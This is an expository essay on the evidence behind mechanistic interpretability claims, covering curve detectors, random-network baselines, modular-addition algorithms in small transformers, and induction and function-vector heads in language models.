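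The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of candidates. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each of the 10,000 neurons would have to pass a test that a meaningless neuron passes by chance only once in 200,000 tries. There is no obvious way to apply this to a judgement such as "that looks like a curve", because nobody knows how often a meaningless neuron looks meaningful to a person.

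### What later tests can repair

The multiple-comparisons problem affects the evidence that led someone to pick the curve detectors, but not a new test carried out after the choice, provided that an accident has no special advantage in passing it. If each of the ten accidents above has a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing a new test, the expected number that pass is 0.1. After a second independent test of the same difficulty, it is 0.001.

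The tests on curve detectors are not completely independent. The images made to excite a neuron and the grids of weights both reflect the same parameters, so if one shows a curve, the other is likely to as well. The angle and reconstruction tests are stronger evidence because a neuron that only looked like a curve detector could easily have failed either one. Casper largely accepted this, and thought the later work on curves left little doubt about how that circuit operates. The charge was mainly against the earlier essay.

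Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend the original evidence more directly. They argue that some patterns, such as those in the curve detectors' weights, are too complex and detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument, and that such patterns are notable "even if they're cherry picked". It would not have mattered, for example, if Robert Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens before he saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century.

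The team is in effect claiming that the chance of an accident is far below one in a thousand, and a rough calculation supports this. If the sign of each of the 25 weights in a grid were a coin toss, any particular pattern of signs would appear in about one in 34 million grids. But the team did not specify one pattern in advance. If a thousand different patterns would have struck them as meaningful, the chance rises to about one in 34,000, and 10,000 grids would contain 0.3 accidents on average. Neighbouring weights may also be correlated, however, which would make smooth shapes more common. An accident is implausible mainly because the same pattern recurs, suitably rotated, across the whole family of curve detectors.

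The curve detectors are almost certainly real, but estimating how common such neurons are requires a count of everything examined.

In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The team also sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, though it had low confidence in some of these and had spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. These figures make it unlikely that the curve detectors were a lone success. However, the team judged for itself which neurons it understood, and it had not put all of them through anything like the tests it ran on the curve detectors. The early layers are also the easiest to study.

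Another worry is that people can understand only the features they would have guessed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, an article in the same series, answers this by describing fifteen neurons that nobody on the team had expected. They fire when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred, and they may help find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background.

*Zoom In* itself included less encouraging cases. One neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which seem unrelated. Elsewhere, a neuron that detects cars feeds a layer in which the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The paper deserves credit for including these examples, but they limit how far the curve circuit can represent the rest of the model. If one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, there are 25 possible connections between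 meanings, and the clean grids of the curve circuit don't show how to interpret them.

An account of how ten neurons respond to arcs also doesn't explain the network's behaviour, such as why InceptionV1 labels one photograph a beagle and another a teapot. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole model, but hoped that enough claims about circuits would add up to an account of the model. They proposed testing an explanation by editing weights and predicting the result. In an example Olah gives, removing a neuron for right-facing animal heads caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. That study is smaller than the one on curves, but it provides more evidence about behaviour.

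### The dead salmon

Brain imaging had faced the multiple-comparisons problem years earlier. In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they analysed the scans as many laboratories would have analysed a person's. They tested whether the signal in each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, differed when a photograph was on display. With a threshold of p < 0.001, they found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

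A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of one in a thousand, about 130 would pass by chance. Requiring active voxels to be next to each other does not help much, because neighbouring voxels have similar signals and so false positives tend to cluster. When the researchers applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels remained active, even at relaxed thresholds.

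Bennett and colleagues also described a second error, which this correction does not fix. If a researcher selects voxels because they correlate strongly with a task and then reports that correlation from the same data, it will be too high, because the selection favoured voxels whose noise happened to raise it. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the voxels with one half of the data and testing them on the other. Testing a circuit on prompts that were not used to choose it guards against the same error.

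Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research can produce the same kind of false finding as the dead-salmon brain scan, with a network of random weights, which has learned nothing, in place of the dead brain. They gave a randomised copy of BERT, a language model, 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from its activations whether each review was favourable. The probe did better than chance. Presumably a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which ones go with praise. Other studies they cite found plausible-looking circuits and sparse-autoencoder features in random networks too.

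Their first remedy is to apply the same method to the trained network and to many randomised copies. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result meets the usual 5% standard only if the trained network beats every copy. In a test on trained BERT, probes for favourable reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not differ significantly from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers.

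For InceptionV1, the same idea would mean giving researchers a mixture of trained and randomised networks, without telling them which was which, and counting the neurons they claimed to understand. If they claimed to understand 50 neurons out of 10,000 in a random network and 3,000 in the trained one, accidents could explain only a small part of the 3,000. That would answer Casper's objection much more directly than another test of the curve detectors, but it would take many hours of human judgement. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which cites Casper on cherry-picking, recommends random comparisons of this general kind, along with testing on random or complete slices of the data and reporting negative cases.

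### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues regard the comparison with random networks as a very weak test. Correcting for the number of tests was enough to fix the salmon result, but they think interpretability has a deeper problem because several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations. One example is circuit non-uniqueness, which can arise when a network has two pathways that each suffice for a task. Both circuits would easily beat a random network, so the comparison could not help choose between them.

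They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify the questions that they want the explanation to answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. An explanation e then has an overall error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

and the best explanation is the one with the smallest error. If only one explanation achieves the minimum, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore, then the problem is identifiable, meaning that the evidence could in principle settle it. If several do, the researchers should report the whole set. Even when there is a single best explanation, they have only limited data, so they should give a range of uncertainty, as a clinical trial does for the effect of a drug.

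The experiment with angles distinguishes between two explanations of neuron 3b:379, that it responds to curves of a certain orientation and that it responds to any shape of that orientation. Both predict nearly the same responses to photographs of clocks and wheels, so more photographs of that kind would not separate them. Drawings of sharp corners do, because the two explanations predict different responses to them.

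The choice of questions therefore affects which explanation comes out best, and researchers are free to choose the questions. Méloux and colleagues accept this because people want explanations for different purposes. They hold that the answer becomes objective once the questions, the candidates and the measure of error are fixed. As with Elgin's electrocardiogram, researchers have to fix these before anyone sees the results. The hand-built circuit looks like a nearly complete explanation of the natural one when tested only on drawn curves, but adding coloured and textured images would raise its error.

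## Modular addition as a case built to be clear

Researchers found the curve detectors by searching an existing network. They can also get a clear case by training a network on a task so narrow that it has little else to learn. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* with addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

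Their network is a single-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It reads two numbers and an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. With so few inputs, the task dataset can include the whole target class, whereas nobody could test the agreement circuit on every English sentence with a singular or plural subject.

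Nanda and colleagues chose modular addition because small networks trained on it show an odd pattern called grokking. The network soon memorises its training sums and, much later, learns to answer other sums too. In the main run, it had memorised the training sums after about 1,400 passes through them, but did well on unseen sums only after about 10,000. They wanted to know what was changing inside the network between those two points.

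### How the network adds

The algorithm resembles adding hours on a clock face. The network represents each number a as the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency.

Take 7 + 9 modulo 12, with k = 1. Each hour is worth 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 9 becomes 270°. The network then combines the two angles using the standard identities for the cosine and sine of a sum:

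cos(210° + 270°) = cos 210° cos 270° − sin 210° sin 270° = 0 − (−0.5)(−1) = −0.5

sin(210° + 270°) = sin 210° cos 270° + cos 210° sin 270° = 0 + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 120°, which is 4 o'clock. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

For c = 4, the angle in the brackets is a full turn, so the score is 1, the highest possible. The score for c = 10, on the opposite side of the clock, is −1.

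One frequency leaves little room for error, because 3 and 5 both score 0.87. The network therefore uses several frequencies and adds up the scores. With k = 5, each hour is worth 150°, so 4 scores 1 again but 3 and 5 now score −0.87. Adding the two frequencies gives 4 a total of 2, and 3 and 5 a total of 0 each. The next-highest totals are now 1 each, for 2 and 6, so the margin has grown from 0.13 to 1.

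The same thing happens in the trained network. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Modulus 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies. The weights that encode the input numbers used only six to any real extent, and the later parts of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

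The activations also fitted the explanation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of cosines and sines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Two attention heads did some of the multiplying that the identities require, and the other two mainly strengthened the signal. The network produces about 1.4 million logits, one for each of the 113 possible answers to each of 12,769 sums, and a weighted sum of just five cosine terms accounted for 95% of their variation.

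The researchers measured how each ablation changed the loss, which is lower when the network puts more probability on the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, a small absolute difference because both losses were well under a millionth. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The remaining 79 neurons fit the account less well, and the researchers left them unchanged in this test.

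This understanding also helped to explain grokking. At each stage of training, the researchers removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. This loss rose between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The network was coming to depend on the algorithm long before its answers to unseen sums improved. They improved suddenly in the last stage, as the network lost what it had memorised.

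### What the researchers removed

A language model has many layers, performs many tasks, and usually rescales its activations between steps. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on one task and left out the rescaling. They also used weight decay, which keeps pushing weights towards zero. Weight decay probably helped to make the mechanism clean by removing the memorised answers in the last stage of training. Without it or some similar pressure, the network never learned to answer unseen sums.

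They also simplified the analysis by ignoring a path that carries information around the MLP, because cutting it did not change accuracy. Cutting it did raise the loss three- or fourfold, though from a very low starting value.

On Elgin's account, these omissions are acceptable, as is the use of distilled water, because they remove sources of confusion. The network can be a telling example of an algorithm that training produced and people could recover. It can also show that a sudden improvement may follow gradual changes inside a network. But Nanda and colleagues presented their study as a proof of concept and noted that larger models use larger and more numerous circuits, so a full-size language model may not use the same algorithm to do sums.

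### Other networks trained to add

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four more random starting points and found the same algorithm each time, but with different frequencies. One run used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. All five networks therefore added angles at a few frequencies, but only one used frequency 14.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed the network's design by fixing its attention at a constant value. Attention is well suited to multiplying cosines and sines, and they wanted to see what would happen without it. The network still learned to add modulo 59, by a method they named the pizza to distinguish it from the clock.

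The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, and the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 4 on the clock has its midpoint on this line, and every other total has its own line. So the network can find the answer from the line, except when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, the midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, which is on every line.

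The score for a candidate now has an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

For 7 + 9 the extra factor is 0.87, and for 5 + 11 it is 0, although the answer to both is 4. The clock method would treat the two sums alike, so a dependence on a − b distinguishes the two methods. In the network with fixed attention, the logits of correct answers depended strongly on a − b. When Zhong and colleagues restricted this network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. They then varied the strength of attention gradually, and networks switched from pizza to clock as it increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

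This sorting left out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others the numbers formed a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, calls circular structure a "robust empirical regularity" of modular-addition studies. This difference may be partly because Zhong and colleagues required an almost perfect match to pure waves. Studies of this task may also have concentrated on the networks that are easiest to explain.

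### Two explanations of the same experiment

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked for a more general algorithm. They trained networks to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a set of objects. Given two reorderings of five objects, the network had to name which of the 120 possible reorderings has the same effect as doing one after the other.

In their account, the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the permutation that matches the product. Since a matrix can also represent a rotation by an angle, the clock algorithm is a special case. They found this method in all the networks they studied, but the networks differed in which matrices they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them. They took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general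 principles, and against strong universality, in which networks share features and circuits. They concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand the others.

Stander, Yu and colleagues then recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets, such as all the permutations that put object 5 in position 1. Each neuron narrows down the result, for example by ruling out permutations that put object 5 in position 1, and enough neurons together identify a single permutation. Other neurons track whether a permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps.

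Both teams had good evidence, but their accounts are hard to separate. In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, two families of matrices explained most of the logits. One family records only whether a permutation is even or odd. Any function that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is a combination of the entries of the other family, plus a constant. A network that sorted permutations by the position of each object would therefore also appear to use these matrices, and ablating everything outside the two families would do it little harm.

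Stander and colleagues found better evidence in the intermediate steps, where the inputs to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset. This favours their account, although they admitted that understanding why the two teams disagreed had taken extensive effort. They called it "incredibly difficult" to be confident of an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

### One algorithm or several

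McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the apparently different methods are the same at a more abstract level. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to split one remainder problem into smaller ones. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, the remainder of 7 + 9 after division by 12 can be found from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, which are 1 and 0. The only number from 0 to 11 with both of those remainders is 4.

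A prime such as 113 cannot be split like this, but a looser version still works. At frequency 1, the neighbours of 4 on the clock face are 3 and 5. At frequency 5, the numbers are in a different order, so the neighbours of 4 are 9 and 11. One neuron might narrow the answer to 3, 4 or 5, and another to 9, 4 or 11, leaving only 4. McCracken and colleagues call these sets of neighbours approximate cosets. They argue that clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all use them. This would also connect modular addition with the cosets that Stander and colleagues found for permutations.

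Their evidence covers many networks with different designs, depths and moduli. In the first layer, they could replace each neuron with the sum of two waves, one for each input number, without reducing accuracy. But part of their conclusion follows almost automatically from this result because, as they note in their proof, any neuron that responds in waves will satisfy their theorem about approximate cosets. Adding that the neurons use approximate cosets is therefore a bit like Elgin's pollster saying that the poll represents everyone who agrees with it.

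Two other results could more easily have contradicted the theory. It predicts that a few frequencies suffice and that their number grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the trained networks followed this pattern. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks also preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. These results make the abstract account more than a relabelling of waves. However, the authors first expected the exact theorem to apply, and loosened it after seeing networks that did not fit.

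In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the distinction between clock and pizza more directly. They downloaded two of the trained networks Zhong and colleagues had used, one of each kind, and examined all the neurons of a given frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc that the pizza method predicts. They also compared hundreds of other networks and found that the two designs were nearly indistinguishable, though the small difference was statistically significant. They concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

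If they are right, the parts of the original explanation about numbers on circles and cosine scores still hold, but the multiplication step between them is in doubt. But they worked with modulus 59 and did not re-examine the network that Nanda and colleagues trained for modulus 113.

Whether networks agree thus depends on how someone describes them, and a broader description supports fewer predictions:

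| Description | Where it holds | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | The main network of Nanda and colleagues | Which ablations will damage that network |
| Adds by the clock method and not the pizza method | Some networks, according to Zhong and colleagues; perhaps none, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Whether the network is less sure of some sums than of others with the same answer |
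| Puts numbers on circles and adds up cosine scores | All five runs by Nanda and colleagues, but not every network that learns to add | That a few frequencies will account for most of the behaviour |
| Narrows the answer down with approximate cosets | All the designs that McCracken and colleagues tested | Roughly how many frequencies a new modulus will need |

Modular addition was a clear case partly because the right mathematical tool, the Fourier transform, was already familiar. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo 113, but earlier studies found no tidy pattern in how they do it, because the usual Fourier transform showed every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applied a version of the transform designed for multiplication, and only a few frequencies remained. The network turns multiplication into addition by writing each number as a power of the same base. Modulo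 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2³⁺², or 2⁵, which leaves a remainder of 2. A researcher with only the usual transform could easily have dismissed this network as too messy to explain.

### When researchers can list every explanation

In the permutation study, a second team happened to look for another explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for alternatives, using networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

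Of all the possible circuits in this network, 85 gave the right answer on all the test data when run alone, with everything else removed. The neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 ways that were consistent with their activations, for a total of 45,543 readings.

A network could compute XOR in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, writing down two algorithms and then searching for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. The search found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

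The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had only one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates brought no clear further reduction. Language models might have fewer readings because they learn many tasks, but they are also vastly larger, which could have the opposite effect.

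These counts probably exaggerate the problem for modular addition. XOR has only four basic inputs, so a circuit can pass by getting four answers right, while the explanation of modular addition had to fit 1.4 million logits. Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only in connections that contribute little. But two careful teams disagreed about the permutation networks even though those networks also produced plenty of data. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones.

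In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that each network has a single correct explanation, the one that describes its actual internal steps. They judge an explanation by its outputs and by how closely its intermediate steps match the network's activations at every layer. This is compatible with the XOR results, because there may be one correct explanation even if the usual tests cannot distinguish it from thousands of others.

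Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity did not single out one explanation either. They suggest that the choice may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control the network, because several explanations could serve equally well. It matters much more if the aim is to understand how the network works, or to claim that another network works the same way. A researcher who stops at the first explanation that passes may not have deliberately chosen the most attractive one, but still does not know how many others would have passed.

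A more cautious researcher could look for rival explanations and, if several survive testing, claim only what they have in common. For modular addition, the researcher would claim only that the circles and the cosine scores exist in the networks that show them, and would leave open how those networks compute the scores from the circles.

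## Induction heads and the step from small models to large ones

Nanda and colleagues could check their account of how a network does modular addition on every sum the network could be given. Researchers who study a small language model usually want to learn about much larger ones, on which many of the same tests require too much computation. The best-known example of this approach is the work on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model repeat sequences from earlier in a text. Elhage and colleagues described them in models with two layers. A follow-up study soon proposed that they might explain most of what large models learn from their prompts.

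### How an induction head works

When a text contains the tokens A B and A later appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. For instance, "leys" follows "Durs" several times in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, so after another "Durs" a model can copy "leys" from an earlier occurrence.

This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the residual stream at B contains the information that A came just before it. When the model reaches the second A, an induction head in a later layer attends to B, because A preceded it, and copies B into the prediction. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because a head's attention to B would depend only on B and the current token, not on what came before B.

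The rule works for any A and B, even if they never appeared together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore identified induction heads by showing models a string of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that came next the first time and also raises that token's logit. Researchers measure the attention part with a prefix-matching score:

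score = average over i of the attention from the second copy of token i to the first copy of token i + 1.

A head that put all its attention in the right place would score 1.

### The evidence from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models with between one and 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. They wanted to explain in-context learning, which they defined as using earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by subtracting a model's loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th.

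In every model with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A score of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Ordinary one-layer models never formed them, and their scores stayed low.

Something else could have caused both changes, so Olsson and colleagues altered some models to let a head take account of the token before the one it attends to, which means an induction head no longer needs a second layer. The altered one-layer models also went through the abrupt change, and the altered two-layer models went through it earlier than unaltered ones.

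The strongest evidence came from ablations. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. This result is easy to interpret because the logits in these models are essentially a sum of contributions from the attention heads and the current token, so any use of earlier text has to come from the heads. In models with MLPs, a head may matter only because an MLP uses its output together with another head's. Ablations in small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but they were weaker evidence about how much of it came from the induction heads.

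The researchers did not ablate heads in their large models because the compute required grows faster than model size. They also had at most 15 snapshots of each large model from training, compared with 200 of each small one, so their claim that changes happened at the same time was less precise for the large models. They therefore rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models.

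They also looked for induction heads that did more than copy. In their largest model, one head attended to the matching word when the model translated a sentence. Another helped label lines such as "June grape" and "blue pear" by category, and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These examples show that induction heads can take part in more abstract tasks, but the researchers had selected the examples and called them anecdotal.

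### Two steps beyond the ablations

Olsson and colleagues presented the wider claim as a hypothesis. Extending their ablation results to in-context learning in general requires two further inferences.

The first is that large models work like small ones. The main argument for this was continuity, since models of every size showed the same abrupt change, roughly the same scores and the same kind of head. If the mechanism changed at some size, one might expect to see a sign of it. But the researchers acknowledged that other mechanisms combining heads across layers might form at the same time, and that large models have room for more of them.

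The other is that the score captures in-context learning as most people understand it. That often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model continues the pattern. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Literal copying cannot produce this answer, because "Cairo" is not in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose their score because it did not depend on a choice of tasks, but this also meant that it could not show which abilities had improved. The score was also about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, which they listed as an unexplained finding. The larger model would presumably do better on a general measure of learning from prompts.

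Testing more small models with the same score would not have helped with either inference.

### Function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested both inferences by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task a prompt demonstrates. If researchers average the output of function-vector heads on prompts about antonyms and insert it into a prompt without useful examples, the model still tends to produce an antonym.

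To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer showed a pattern. They then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts and measured how much this restored the right answer. They did this in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and compared the top 2% of heads of each kind. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

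Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores. Ablating the strongest induction heads could damage few-shot learning because some of them also carried function vectors. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each type of head while sparing the top heads of the other type. They removed 1% to 20% of all heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

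In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads reduced it far more, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a study of that model alone would have been misleading about the larger ones.

On the score that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from measuring different things.

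The comparison slightly favoured function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. However, they used separate tasks for selection and testing, and the difference in selection would not explain why induction heads mattered no more than random ones. The function-vector category may also be too broad. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides these heads in three Pythia models into one group that promotes the demonstrated task and another that works against it.

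Induction heads still matter in larger models when a task depends on repetition. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers removed all the induction heads from several models. Those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could then predict artificial token sequences no better than chance, while a model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it is trained and built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models which gained layers during training, or ran the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than an ordinary model did.

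### Training a model without a reason to copy

Induction heads might be a necessary stage in a model's development even if they do little for few-shot learning once the model is trained. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Perhaps these heads start by copying and later do something more general.

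Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a model with a billion parameters while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the total. By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a model trained normally. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and there was no abrupt change.

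A control run showed that the choice of tokens mattered. When the researchers ignored the same number of tokens at random, the model copied with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps. The normal model had reached 93.7%, and the model whose training did not reward copying had reached 13.3%.

The altered model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a capital city, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. The two models also began to improve at about the same time.

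They then recalculated the loss score using only tokens that copying could not predict. The abrupt rise disappeared, even in the normal model. The sudden gain that Olsson and colleagues had interpreted as in-context learning was therefore mostly a gain in copying.

The experiment did not remove copying entirely, so weak copying might still help other abilities develop. The main comparison also used only one training run of each kind, and both models did poorly on many of the tasks. But few-shot learning can evidently develop without the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads.

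### Four things that can recur

Induction heads are easy to find. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.869 in each of eight small models, whereas a random head would score about 0.011. But removing the strongest induction head in each model significantly reduced copying in only some of them, including two Pythia models, and had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing one head is a limited test, because other induction heads may compensate. In the models where the head mattered, removing the MLP in the same layer could do as much damage or more.

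Saying that a circuit "recurs" can therefore mean at least four things:

| What recurs | What it would mean for induction heads | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | Models find the earlier A and copy what followed it by the same steps | Trace what each head passes to the next |
| The type of component | Each model has a head that attends and copies in this way | Score every head on repeated random tokens |
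| The exact component | The same head does the job throughout training | Compare snapshots of one model |
| The causal role | The same behaviour suffers when the heads are gone | Ablate them, and compare with random heads |

Heads in different models can meet the same definition of an induction head but work through different steps. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second way to build a head that meets their definition. A head in an earlier layer finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it.

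### One family of models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks, including subject-verb agreement and completing a sentence with the right name. For each training snapshot, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept 80% of the model's performance.

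The same types of component appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Induction heads, for example, usually appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Individual components did not always keep their functions. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to copy the right name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this function late in training, just as a head six layers deeper took it over. The model's performance remained stable.

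Tigges and colleagues examined the algorithm only for the name task. At each of three steps, they compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with that of ablating everything that could feed into the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% at the last step. This held through later training and in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest model lacked one type of head that the others used. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

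This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the heads that carry it out change, just as the separately trained networks added by the same method at different frequencies. But the Pythia models share a design and a training dataset, and all but the smallest could do these tasks. Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### The same attention pattern with a different effect

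Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three models from different families. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses about a billion per token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated them as a group, and compared the result with ablating random heads from the same layers. In the name task, if a prompt mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something away, the right name is Mary and the repeated name is John. The table gives the change in accuracy on this task, in percentage points.

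| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those attending to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Those attending to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Those attending to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models preferred the right name on more than 99% of prompts, and all three had heads with each pattern. But the type of head that mattered most in Pythia hindered the other two models. Pythia also had the head that attended most selectively to the right name, yet removing the group that head belonged to slightly improved accuracy.

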